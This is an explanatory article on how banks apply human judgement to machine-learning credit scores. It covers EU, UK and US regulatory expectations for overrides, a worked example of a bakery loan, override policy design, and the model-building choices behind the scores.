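# Human judgement applied to machine-learning credit scores, and the understanding it requires

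## How a credit score is made and where people change it

A credit score is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a loan. Lenders produce it with a statistical model built from the records of past borrowers, and use it to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. Traditional models fit on a single page. Some lenders now use machine-learning models, which have many more parameters and can capture more complicated patterns, but are harder for a person to follow.

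People can usually change the result of either kind of model. A bank's risk department may raise the estimates for a whole industry because it expects trouble there, or a loan officer may approve a loan to one shop that the model would reject. The term "human judgement" covers all such changes.

### One application, from data to decision

Suppose a two-year-old bakery asks a bank for €60,000 to buy a second oven. The bank gathers the application form, the bakery's accounts, a year of transactions on its current account, and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people and firms pay their debts. The model uses these data to estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually one year. Inputs that help distinguish safer borrowers from riskier ones, such as a late payment or a small cash reserve, are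 called risk drivers. The model gives the bakery a PD of 10%.

The bank then compares the PD with its cut-off, the level above which its rule is to decline the loan. The cut-off here is 8%, and the bakery's PD is above it. Whether a person looks at the case next depends largely on the size and type of the loan. In the summer of 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), models supported people who made the credit decision, except on small retail loans, where banks often automated the decision. The banks meant different things by keeping a "human in the loop", and at some it meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

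A loan officer at the bakery's bank does read the file, which shows that the bakery paid one loan instalment 35 days late. The loan officer telephones the owner, who explains that she was in hospital that month and that nobody else had access to the account. A letter from the hospital confirms her stay. This is soft information, the lenders' term for knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as a number. The loan officer decides that the late payment is not a sign of financial trouble, approves the loan and writes down the reason.

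### Scorecards and boosted trees

Many credit models add up evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, rather than in probabilities. The odds are the probability of default (PD) divided by one minus the PD, so the model's PD of 10% gives odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111, and log-odds of about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can keep adding and subtracting without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. Equal steps in log-odds also multiply the odds by the same factor, wherever the borrower started. Adding 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the odds.

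A scorecard is a simple model of this type, in which each input adds a fixed amount. Developers usually estimate the amounts by logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights which best fit the outcomes of past loans. An invented scorecard for the bakery might look like this:

| Input | The bakery | Added to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | the same for everyone | −2.7 |
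| Time in business | under three years | +0.4 |
| Late payments in the past year | one | +0.7 |
| Cash reserve | over two months of costs | −0.6 |
| Total | PD of 10% | −2.2 |

In practice, lenders rescale these amounts into whole points, often reversing the sign so that more points mean a safer borrower. A loan officer can add up the points by hand, or leave out one line to see its effect. Without the late payment, the bakery's log-odds would be −2.9 and its PD about 5.2%, well under the cut-off, so the late payment alone accounts for the refusal. On this scorecard, a late payment adds the same 0.7 to the log-odds of every applicant who has one.

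Gradient-boosted trees, a common machine-learning method in credit, combine many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the borrower paid late and, if so, whether its cash would cover a month of costs. Each path through the questions ends in a number. The method builds the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to get the log-odds. Because one path can combine several questions, the effect of one input can depend on the others. A late payment might add 0.9 to the log-odds for a firm with little cash but only 0.1 for a firm with plenty.

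Nobody can do this addition on paper for a model of realistic size. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed rules for banks, showed how quickly even one tree grows in its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021). A tree with two levels of questions can produce at most four different predictions from three variables, while a tree with ten levels can produce up to 1,024 predictions from 1,023 variables. Lenders therefore rely on explanation tools, which describe how the inputs influenced a particular output.

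The boundary between the two families is partly a matter of convention. As the EBA pointed out, linear regression is itself a simple form of machine learning, and it becomes steadily less tractable as developers add more complicated terms. Bankers tend to use "machine learning" only for models with many parameters that can represent non-linear relations, and this narrower usage is more helpful here.

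### Adjusting a model and overriding a result

People exercise judgement when they develop the model and again when they apply its estimates to borrowers. The EBA treats these two uses of judgement separately because a complex model makes each difficult in a different way.

An expert adjustment changes the model, or its estimates for a whole group of borrowers. Developers decide which risk drivers to keep and check that each affects the result in a way that makes economic sense. They may also use their experience to choose the settings that fix a model's structure, such as the depth of its trees. Calibration, which brings the estimated PDs into line with the default rates the bank expects, also involves judgement. For example, if the data come from years of cheap energy, the bank may decide to raise the PD of every bakery. Such a correction is called an overlay when the bank adds it to the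 results of a whole portfolio or sector after the model has run. Overlays are familiar in banks' accounting for expected loan losses, and the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, asks what prompts them. The possible answers include known weaknesses in a model, economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension.

An override changes the model's result for one borrower by altering either the input or the output. Suppose the bakery's accounts include a one-off insurance payout under sales. An analyst could remove the payout and rerun the model, which is an input override, or leave the data alone and lower the resulting PD from 10% to 7%, which is an output override. The model's weights determine how much an input override changes the result, but an analyst making an output override has to supply the size of the change as well as the reason for it.

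Lenders also classify overrides by direction. A low-side override approves an applicant whom the model would decline, as in the bakery's case. A high-side override declines an applicant whom the model would approve. For example, a loan officer might decline a courier firm with a PD of 3%, which is within the cut-off, after learning that its only large customer is leaving. The names come from scorecards on which a high number of points is good, so low-side overrides apply to applicants with a high PD.

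### Why a lending model may also set a bank's capital

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs against credit risk. It sorts borrowers into rating grades of similar risk and assigns each grade one probability of default (PD), based on default rates over many years. A higher PD usually means the bank needs more capital.

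EU law requires that the ratings a bank uses to calculate its capital requirement also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk. This rule, which supervisors call the use test, prevents a bank from keeping one model for lending and a more flattering one for the regulator. The EBA said the test was meant to ensure that banks believe in their models and do not use them merely to reduce capital. Because the same ratings serve both purposes, an override that moves a borrower to a better grade can lower the bank's capital requirement as well as the borrower's interest rate.

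The same link can slow the use of machine learning in lending, because a bank that wants to use boosted trees for loan approvals may have to show that they also meet the stricter conditions for capital models. The EBA acknowledged that this could discourage banks from adopting them. One of those conditions is that human judgement complements the statistical model, which the EBA interprets as requiring people to understand the model.

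### How far banks use machine learning in credit

Published figures for how many banks use AI in credit decisions range from nearly all to about one in seven, mostly because they count different things. The highest figure comes from a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, which FT Longitude carried out in June and July 2026. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 299 of the 300 banks used AI in their credit and risk decisions. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI systems, sponsored the survey, and it counted both generative AI and older predictive models as AI. Only 10% of the executives said that AI already made credit or risk decisions autonomously at their banks, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026).

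Supervisors' headline figures are nearly as high and even less specific to credit. Machado (2026) said in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on behalf of the ECB's supervisors, that more than 85% of large banks use AI in some form. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) gives 92% for EU banks. Both figures include banks that use AI only for chatbots or for summarising documents. The EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, which draws on survey answers from 2024, also counts regression analysis as an AI method, so a traditional scorecard could qualify.

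The ECB's workshops allow a narrower estimate. Ten of the participating banks used AI for credit scoring, and according to the ECB they made up about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in live use. That implies around 15 banks in total, or roughly 14% of the 110 large banks in the ECB's 2024 data. The current share is probably higher, since Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) described a strong increase between 2023 and 2024 in *AI's impact on banking*. They found that the workshop banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring. None used generative AI for it, and many kept their older models running beside the new ones, at least for a time.

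The evidence on capital calculations is older and suggests slower adoption. The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) found that most institutions still relied on variants of regression, and only a few used decision trees or other machine-learning techniques. The accompanying consultation drew just 14 responses, too few to establish exact shares but more useful for showing how banks used machine learning. Its tasks included selecting risk drivers for a conventional model and building a rival model to check the official one. In another arrangement, which the EBA had described earlier, a conventional model assigns the grade and a machine-learning module then raises or lowers it after analysing text, doing part of what a loan officer does with soft information.

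### What a person must know to improve a score

To improve a credit score, a person must know something that the score leaves out, which requires knowing what went into it. This is the central difficulty of overriding a machine-learning model, and the bakery example shows how it arises.

The hospital letter provides information that the scorecard doesn't use. The scorecard adds 0.7 for every late payment, whatever the cause, so the loan officer has good grounds for removing the 0.7 and treating the bakery as a borrower with a PD of 5.2%. Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with boosted trees, which give the same 5.2% to a bakery with no late payment. Because this bakery has plenty of cash, its late payment adds only 0.1, and its PD is 5.7%. The data include nothing about the hospital, but the score already reflects the letter's main implication, that the bakery had the money and merely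 failed to send it, because the trees take the cash reserve into account.

A loan officer who still subtracts the usual 0.7 gets log-odds of −3.5 and a PD of 2.9%, just over half of what the evidence supports. The bank would approve the loan either way, but it would charge too little interest for the risk and might hold too little capital against it. This mistake is called double counting, which means changing a score for a fact whose effect is already in the score.

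The loan officer could not spot the mistake from the bakery's file alone. They would also have to know how the model treats a late payment when the borrower has cash in hand. Some banks may be willing to go without that knowledge. IT-Online reports that in the FT Longitude survey, 63% of executives said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain.

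## Who may override a score, and on what grounds

EU law obliges a bank that uses its model under the IRB approach to combine the model with human judgement. Supervisors expect the people who exercise that judgement to change the model's result only in exceptional cases and to understand how the model reached it, even though many bank executives may be willing to accept an opaque model. These rules formally apply to models used to calculate capital requirements, but the use test extends them to everyday lending. A lender outside the IRB approach can still use them as a template for its own policy.

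### What EU law requires

The rules are in the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), the EU's main rulebook on bank capital. Article 171 requires a bank to have clear criteria for assigning borrowers to rating grades, and to document its process well enough for an outsider to understand and reproduce an assignment. Overrides have to meet this standard too. If a loan officer moves a bakery up two grades because "the owner seems reliable", an outsider can't work out why it moved two grades and not one.

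Article 174(e) requires a bank that uses a statistical model to complement it with human judgement and oversight, look for errors caused by the model's weaknesses, and consider relevant information that the model leaves out. The article does not specify how many loans to review or how many scores to change.

Article 172(3) requires the bank to write down in advance when people may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process and who may approve an override. The bank must also document each override and analyse how the borrowers concerned performed afterwards.

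*Article 189 Corporate Governance* (2019) also requires the bank's management body, or a committee it designates, and senior management to approve all material aspects of the rating process and to have a general understanding of the rating systems. None of the four articles specifies how well a loan officer or credit analyst must understand the model before overriding it.

### Why understanding matters most where people apply judgement

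The EBA (2021) addressed that gap in its discussion paper on machine learning. It reasoned that understanding the model well matters most where people apply judgement, and that what they need to understand depends on their task. People who build the model must be able to assess its assumptions and whether each risk driver contributes to the estimate in a way that fits the driver's economic meaning. People who override a result must be able to consider how the model behaves on that prediction.

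The EBA accepted two kinds of reason for an override. The first is a fact that the score does not already contain, such as the hospital letter when the bakery's bank uses a scorecard. The second is that the model's logic is misleading for a particular borrower. Suppose an ice-cream parlour applies for a loan in February, when its account is nearly empty, as it is every winter. If the bank trained its model mainly on shops that trade all year, the model may treat the low balance as a sign of distress. The data contain all the relevant facts, but the analyst knows that the usual relation between cash and default does not hold for this firm. In both cases, the EBA would limit the override to matters that the automatic rating does not cover sufficiently.

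The EBA kept these recommendations in its 2023 follow-up report but softened the wording. It now recommended that staff who make overrides be able to consider the model's behaviour, where in 2021 it had written that they "need to be able to". The banks and trade associations that answered its consultation generally agreed with the recommendations. Some confirmed that machine learning can make it harder to apply judgement while developing a model, and one association considered this the greatest challenge in developing such models for capital purposes.

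The EBA also recommended giving everyone who uses the model a short summary of its main risk drivers and how they relate to the predictions. The summary would not have prevented the double counting in the bakery's case, because it could correctly state that late payments raise the PD and still omit that the increase almost disappears when a firm has plenty of cash. The loan officer would have to look at how the model treated this particular bakery to discover that.

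The EBA based its argument on the law and on the logic of the task. It did not measure whether people who understand a model make better overrides.

### What the ECB expects for machine-learning models

The ECB's *Guide to internal models* (2026) sets out more detailed expectations. The ECB added a section on machine learning in July 2025 because, it said, the industry had asked for clarification, and the June 2026 edition keeps that section. The guide describes how the ECB interprets the law and does not create new legal duties.

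In the guide, an override is a discretionary change, based on judgement, to an input, an intermediate result or the final output of the rating process. This excludes several things that lenders might loosely call overrides:

| Action | Does the ECB count it as an override? |
|---|---|
| An analyst answers a standard question about the quality of a firm's management | No, the answer is an ordinary input to the rating |
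| The system automatically worsens the rating of every borrower more than 30 days late | No, the rule leaves no discretion |
| An analyst removes a one-off insurance payout from sales | Yes, an input override |
| An analyst lowers the PD from 10% to 5.2% | Yes, an output override |
| A manager leaves the PD at 10% but approves the loan anyway | No, the manager has made an exception to lending policy |

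The last row matters for the bakery because if the bank approves the loan as an exception to its policy, the rating and the capital requirement continue to reflect a PD of 10%, whereas overriding the rating changes both. The ECB expects banks to document and report policy exceptions as well, but these belong in a separate log because they are not overrides.

Answering standard questions (the first row) can involve as much judgement as an override. Under EBA guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), banks should therefore set clear criteria so that employees answer consistently and similar borrowers get the same grade.

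For machine-learning models, the ECB expects everyone responsible for an override to have an in-depth understanding of the factors behind the original result. They should consider explanation tools before overriding, and the ECB advises banks to document which ones they considered each time. The explanations should be robust, accurate and "actionable", meaning that someone could act on them, for example by making an override. If the model has a large number of inputs, the record should also describe the information that the model did not capture and why it is relevant. Done properly, this record helps the bank check that an override does not count the same information twice.

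Input overrides require particular care because financial figures depend on each other. If the analyst removes the insurance payout from the bakery's sales but forgets to remove it from profit, the profit margin will look higher than before, and the model may lower the PD when it should raise it. The ECB asks banks to consider such economic relations between the variables they adjust, and expects the person making the change to have comprehensive information on the inputs. It also wants banks to monitor input and output overrides separately, and to treat both as exceptional when the model uses machine learning.

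The ECB expects a bank to question the design of its model, especially its complexity, if overrides become too frequent or too large, or if inappropriate justifications accumulate. When experienced analysts repeatedly give reasons that the score already covers, for example, the model may be too complicated for them to tell what it covers.

### Basel, UK and US guidance in late 2026

The EU articles closely follow the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital. The Basel Committee's chapter on IRB requirements, CRE36, justifies human judgement on the grounds that models generally use only part of the available information. Banks must have written guidance on how to combine judgement with model results, and must name the people who approve overrides. They must also monitor cases in which people overrode a model's rating, excluded variables or altered inputs, and track the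 performance of overridden ratings separately. Most of this text dates from 2004 and makes no special provision for machine learning.

The UK kept the EU articles when it left the Union. On 1 January 2027 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, will replace them with its own rules under the same article numbers. A UK banking group will be able to use models approved by foreign regulators for a small part of its lending, but only if senior managers at the foreign subsidiary meet the familiar standard of a general understanding of the rating system and a detailed comprehension of its reports. The estimates must also not rest purely on judgement. In a separate statement on model risk, SS1/23, the PRA asks banks to have their adjustments to model results, including overlays and overrides, independently reviewed.

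US guidance has moved in a different direction. For 15 years its central document was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter that treated overrides as a sign that a model had limitations or was not working as intended. It advised banks to analyse the reasons for overrides and track their results. It added that if overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model, the model often needed revision.

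On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses model use, validation and monitoring in more general terms, and those parts no longer mention overrides. The guidance mentions overlays as a possible response when a model stops performing as expected. It also advises users to understand a model's limitations and supplement its output with other information. Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies recommend testing that judgement by comparing the model's results with real outcomes.

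The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance covers machine-learning models such as boosted-tree credit scores but excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a language model that drafts the loan officer's reasons for an override. The ECB's guide is more specific, which makes it the more useful basis for an override policy at a bank that operates on both sides of the Atlantic.

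### Writing an override policy

Suppose the bakery's bank has switched to boosted trees and needs an override policy to go with them. Four of its rating grades are relevant here:

| Grade | PD range | PD assigned to the grade | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 2%, up to 4% | 3% | Approve |
| 5 | Over 4%, up to 6% | 5% | Approve |
| 6 | Over 6%, up to 8% | 7% | Approve |
| 7 | Over 8%, up to 12% | 10% | Decline |

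Loan officers know the borrowers best, but the bank employs hundreds of them and would struggle to give them all the in-depth understanding that the ECB expects. Loan officers therefore propose overrides and collect the evidence, and a small group of trained credit analysts examines the score and decides whether to change it. But an analyst who has never met the borrower depends on what the loan officer chose to write down.

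**Permitted grounds and reason codes.** The ECB asks for clear and exhaustive justifications, which a box marked "other" would not provide. The bank allows four grounds and gives each a code, so it can later count how often each one occurs.

| Code | Permitted ground | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Verified cause of a past event, which the data do not record | A hospital letter explains a late payment |
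| A2 | Documented future event, which the data do not yet reflect | A major customer has given notice |
| B1 | Incorrect or unrepresentative input | Sales include an insurance payout |
| C1 | A usual relation in the model does not hold for this borrower | An ice-cream parlour has little cash in winter |

The policy also lists reasons the bank will not accept. These include the loan's expected profit and the fact that an applicant narrowly missed the cut-off, since neither bears on whether the borrower will repay. A long relationship with the bank may well help predict repayment, but the model already uses the account history. If a loan officer finds a sound reason that has no code, the team that owns the policy decides whether to add a code for it.

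An override needs more than a valid code. The hospital letter meets the description of A1 under both of the bank's models. On the old scorecard, it would move the bakery from grade 7 to grade 5. The boosted trees already put the bakery in grade 5, with a PD of 5.7%, and removing the entire effect of the late payment would lower the PD only to 5.2%. The analyst should therefore accept the letter as genuine but leave the grade unchanged. This is why the analyst is asked to state on the form both the new evidence and what the model has already taken into account.

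The ECB expects a bank's policy to set limits on overrides, for example on how many grades a rating may move and what share of borrowers may have an overridden rating. It wants stricter limits on improvements than on deteriorations, but does not prescribe the numbers. At this bank, an analyst may improve a rating by one grade and a senior credit officer by two. Either may worsen it by up to three. The limits apply to the final grade, so nobody can avoid them by changing an input. If overrides affect more than 5% of borrowers in a year, the bank reviews both the model and the policy.

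The stricter limit on improvements guards against employees who want to close a sale and against a bank that wants to reduce its capital requirement. But if the model errs equally often in both directions and the bank corrects more of the errors that make borrowers look too safe, its ratings will become too pessimistic on average. This is prudent from a supervisor's point of view, but some sound borrowers will pay more or be refused.

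Limits also do little to detect double counting. The loan officer's mistake with the boosted trees cuts the bakery's PD from 5.7% to 2.9%, but this improves the rating by only one grade, from 5 to 4, which is within the analyst's limit. A limit caps the harm a bad override can do, but someone still has to examine the reasoning behind it.

A second person must approve every override at this bank. For non-retail loans, Article 173 of the CRR already requires someone who does not directly benefit from granting the credit to complete or approve the rating. The bank's approver works in the risk department and has no sales target. The approver sees the evidence and the original score before the proposed grade, so that they can form their own view of how large the change should be.

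The bank can test whether its analysts agree by having several of them rate the same sample of borrowers independently and comparing their results against a threshold set in advance. The ECB expects this test where human judgement is the main component of a rating, but the bank can also use it for overrides. If one analyst would raise a borrower's rating by two grades and another would leave it unchanged, the written criteria are probably too vague.

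The ECB's section on overrides does not set an expiry date, but banks must review ratings at least once a year, and an override should not outlast the rating it changed. It may need to end sooner. On the old scorecard, a late payment counted for one year. Once it dropped out of the data, the bakery's PD would have fallen from 10% to 5.2% without an override. If the bank had kept subtracting 0.7 from the log-odds because of the hospital letter, the PD would have fallen to about 2.7%. The analyst's correction was right when it was made, but the bank would now have been correcting for the same late payment twice. The bank therefore ends each override after 12 months, or earlier if the relevant input or circumstance changes.

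The ECB expects banks to keep the information from each stage of the rating, including interim results, and the reasons for any override. Larger changes call for fuller records. Keeping the original result is especially important because a bank that saves only the final grade cannot later test whether an override helped.

### A completed override record

Suppose the courier firm that is about to lose its only large customer has applied for a van loan. A completed record might look like this:

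| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Courier firm, €40,000 loan for a van |
| Model | Boosted trees, version 3.2 |
| Original result | PD 3.0%, grade 4, approve |
| New evidence | Customer's letter of 2 November 2026, ending its contract on 31 January 2027. Bank statements show that it provides 60% of the firm's receipts |
| Reason code | A2, documented future event |
| What the model already used | Receipts up to October 2026. According to the explanation tool (Shapley values), steady receipts lowered the PD more than any other factor. No input covers contracts or notice periods |
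| Change | Input override. Analyst reduced monthly receipts from €50,000 to €20,000 and adjusted costs, profit and expected cash to match |
| Revised result | PD 9.0%, grade 7, decline |
| Extent | Three grades worse, within the limit |
| Proposed by | Loan officer, 9 November 2026 |
| Decided by | Credit analyst, 10 November 2026 |
| Approved by | Risk officer, 11 November 2026 |
| Expires | 11 November 2027, or earlier if the firm finds replacement work |

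A reviewer can follow the reasoning without having met the firm's owner. The notice is new information, and the model relied heavily on the receipts that will disappear. The analyst also adjusted the related figures, so the model did not score a firm that had lost 60% of its income but kept all its profit. A bare entry such as "customer risk, downgraded to 7" would have led to the same decision, but nobody could have checked whether the score already reflected the loss.

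The approver could still disagree with the analyst, who assumed that the firm would not replace the lost customer. A different assumption might have kept the firm in grade 6. Rerunning the model shows the effect of an assumption but not whether it is correct, so the approver should ask about the €20,000 as well as the letter.

### Can judgement be required and also rare?

EU law requires judgement, yet the ECB wants overrides of machine-learning models to be exceptional. A bank can meet both expectations if it reviews many scores and changes few. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications from small firms in a year. Its analysts examine the 200 that are close to the cut-off or have unusual data, and change the rating in 20 cases, or 2% of all applications.

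How often a bank should override scores depends on the type of lending. The ECB expects banks to rely more on a statistical model when they have more relevant observations, and it considers overrides less likely for retail loans because the information is highly standardised. A bank that lends to 40 shipping companies therefore has a stronger case for frequent overrides than one with a million credit-card customers.

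A low override rate does not prove that a model is good. Analysts may leave scores alone because the scores are accurate, or because they do not understand the model well enough to challenge it, which should worry the bank. The ECB's requirement of in-depth understanding could even contribute to low override rates, since fewer people will qualify to override a model that is harder to understand.

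Banks can also reduce the override rate by turning employees' judgements into model inputs. Suppose 12 of the 20 overrides concern late payments caused by illness. The bank could add a standard question about the verified cause of a late payment and include the answer in the model. The ECB would then no longer count the employee's assessment as an override, even though the employee would be making much the same judgement. This may be an improvement, because with enough cases the bank can estimate the effect of illness from data instead of relying on an analyst's guess. But the override rate would fall whether or not the new question made the scores more accurate.

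Under the ECB's approach, a bank should consider adding a reason to its model if that reason systematically triggers overrides, and should tighten its override policy if overrides do not consistently improve accuracy. Over time, this should remove overrides for recurring reasons and leave mostly those based on facts too specific or too rare for the model to learn from, such as the terms of one firm's contract.

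The two expectations are hardest to reconcile when conditions change faster than the model. Suppose energy prices double, and the analysts know of 40 bakeries whose accounts do not yet show the effect. Each override might be justified, but together with the usual 20 they would exceed the bank's 5% limit. Different analysts might also choose different amounts for the same shock. Changing the model would be more consistent, but the ECB must first approve material changes. In the meantime, the bank can adjust the estimates for all its bakeries at once, which leaves the decision to the people who build and calibrate the model.

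## Expert choices while the model is built and calibrated

Before a bank scores any applicants, the model's developers decide what counts as a default, which facts the model may use, how complicated it may become and how to convert its results into PDs. A mistake at this stage affects every borrower the model later scores. These decisions also determine what an override can add, since an analyst can only supply what the developers left out. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces EU guidelines under which banks should analyse how such judgements affect the model's performance, and record the reasons, assumptions and experts involved.

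### Agreeing on what counts as a default

A model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of past loans. Some labels need little judgement. Under EU rules, for example, a borrower who is more than 90 days late on a material amount is in default. But a bank must also record a default when it considers a borrower unlikely to pay in full without steps such as seizing collateral, even if no payment is late. If a bakery asks for smaller instalments, one analyst may reach that conclusion while another may think the bakery is only having a slow winter.

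The ECB expects banks to give clear guidelines for such labels and to check regularly that different people do not apply them in systematically different ways. Suppose two analysts independently review the same 100 struggling firms:

| | B: unlikely to pay | B: likely to pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unlikely to pay | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| A: likely to pay | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

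The two analysts agree on 84 firms, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If each analyst kept the same totals but picked firms at random, they would both choose "unlikely" for 6% of firms (0.30 × 0.20) and "likely" for 56% (0.70 × 0.80), so they would agree on 62%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

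Analyst A was the stricter one in 13 of the 16 disagreements, which kappa does not show. If A usually handles bakeries and B usually handles cafés, the model will learn that bakeries are riskier, even though part of the difference comes from the analysts. Nobody could detect this effect later from one bakery's file. Before it trains the model, the bank should go through the 16 cases with both analysts, clarify the guideline and repeat the test on new firms.

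A bank with very few defaults, such as the lender to 40 shipping companies, may train its model on ratings from an outside agency instead. The ECB calls this a shadow rating model. It learns to reproduce the agency's opinion, which may reflect more than the chance of default. Some agency ratings also account for how much lenders would recover after a default. The ECB expects banks to justify using such a model and to adjust the ratings if they measure anything besides default risk.

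### Choosing risk drivers

Banks told the EBA that, even when machine learning searches the data for risk drivers, people should check whether the chosen drivers are complete and make business sense. The search can find factors that accompanied default in the past, but someone has to judge whether there is a reason for the relationship to continue.

Suppose the search at the bakery's bank finds new candidate drivers. The number of days a firm is overdrawn each month has an obvious economic meaning, so the developers keep it. A flag showing that the bank's restructuring team has the file predicts default even better, but employees set it only after a firm gets into trouble. It would make the model look excellent on old data but be useless for new applicants. A loan officer who knows when colleagues fill in the field would notice this problem, which a statistician looking at the column of data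 might miss.

The third driver is the hour when the owner submitted the application, because firms that apply after midnight default more often. Perhaps their owners work alone and have no time during the day. If so, the number of employees might be a more direct measure of the same thing. The EBA expects banks to investigate in this way when a non-financial variable turns out to matter, and to consider whether a financial one would work just as well.

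The EBA also advises banks to avoid large numbers of drivers and drivers that add no significant predictive information. For the remaining drivers, it recommends measuring how each one affects the output while the others stay the same, and checking whether the effect fits the driver's economic meaning. With boosted trees, a driver's average effect is not enough, because the effect can differ between groups of borrowers. For example, a late payment might add 0.9 to the log-odds for firms with little cash and 0.1 for those with plenty. The average might be 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. Developers who know the business can suggest which groups to examine separately.

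### Setting the model's structure

Hyperparameters are settings that fix a model's structure or control how it learns, such as the depth of its trees or the minimum number of loans at the end of each path through a tree. They affect how the model scores borrowers, even though they look like technical details.

In the EBA's example, a decision tree of depth 2 gives at most 4 predictions, and one of depth 10 gives up to 1,024. Suppose the bank has 20,000 past loans, of which 800 defaulted. Each prediction is then based on an average of 5,000 loans and 200 defaults at depth 2, but only about 20 loans and fewer than one default at depth 10. The deeper tree will mostly fit chance patterns in the old data, which is called overfitting.

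Depth also limits how far the effect of one input can depend on another. If every tree in a boosted model has only one split, the model adds up separate effects, and a late payment counts the same for everyone, as on a scorecard. With two splits per path, the effect of a late payment can depend on the borrower's cash. After a developer changes the depth from 1 to 2, the bakery's late payment could therefore lower its score less because of its cash. A loan officer who doesn't know this could then make the same allowance again.

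Developers can choose hyperparameters from experience or by testing different settings on data. Testing requires three separate samples: one to fit the model, one to compare settings and one to measure the final model's performance. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tried 625 combinations of settings for most of the models in a benchmark of boosted trees. Even a search of that size involves judgement, because someone chose the four settings to vary and the values to try. The ECB expects banks to base the choice on how well the model predicts new cases unless they can justify another method. They should also document the settings so that others can rebuild the model.

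### Preventing risk from falling when it should rise

A flexible model can learn an absurd relationship if it has too few examples. Suppose the bakery's bank has these past loans to young firms with plenty of cash. A payment counts as missed if it did not arrive on time, so the bakery has one missed payment.

| Missed payments in the past year | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | PD with a constraint |
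|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| One | 100 | 6 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Two | 25 | 2 | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Three or more | 15 | 0 | 0.0% | 5.7% |

An unconstrained tree can separate the last 15 firms from the rest and give them a PD near zero. An applicant with two missed payments could then improve its score by missing a third. Fifteen loans are very weak evidence for such a low PD. Even if the true PD were 5.7%, there would be a 41% chance of no defaults among them (0.943^15).

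A monotonic constraint forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction, or stay level, as an input rises. With this constraint, the tree can split firms by missed payments only if the group with more of them has the higher default rate. It can separate firms that have missed any payments from those that have missed none, because their default rates are 5.7% (8 of 140) and 5.2%. No further split is allowed. For example, firms with three or more missed payments have a default rate of 0%, while those with one or two have a rate of 6.4%. All 140 firms with missed payments therefore get a PD of 5.7%.

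The constraint has corrected the direction of the effect, but not necessarily its size. A firm with three missed payments may well have a risk above 5.7%, but this segment contains too little data to show it. An analyst reviewing such a firm might have good grounds for an override.

Koklev measured how much constraints reduce accuracy, using five public datasets and three programs for building boosted trees. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the percentage fall in AUC, averaged over the three programs. For the last column, Koklev reversed the constraints in one program so that, for instance, a higher income could only raise the PD.

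| Dataset | Loans or firms used for training | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Fall with directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, US online loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit, consumer loans | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

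Sensible constraints barely reduced predictive performance on the two largest datasets. In the Taiwanese data, they also removed a dip like the one in the example, where a longer payment delay appeared to lower risk. The German results are too uncertain to support a conclusion because the test sample had only 300 borrowers.

For the Polish companies, constraints on 41 financial ratios reduced the AUC by 2.4% and worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between PDs and outcomes, by 12.9%. Koklev suggests that there were too many constraints for the amount of data. But reversing the directions of the constraints did less than twice as much damage, so some of the original directions may have been wrong. The right direction can be hard to choose, because a high ratio of sales to assets, for example, may indicate an efficient firm or one that has stopped investing.

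The expert has to know both the economics and how the data are coded. If a field records payment behaviour from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor, a constraint written for the opposite scale will do serious harm. Inputs with no clear direction should be left unconstrained. Koklev gives age as an example, since both the youngest and the oldest borrowers may be riskier than those in between.

### Calibrating to long-run default rates

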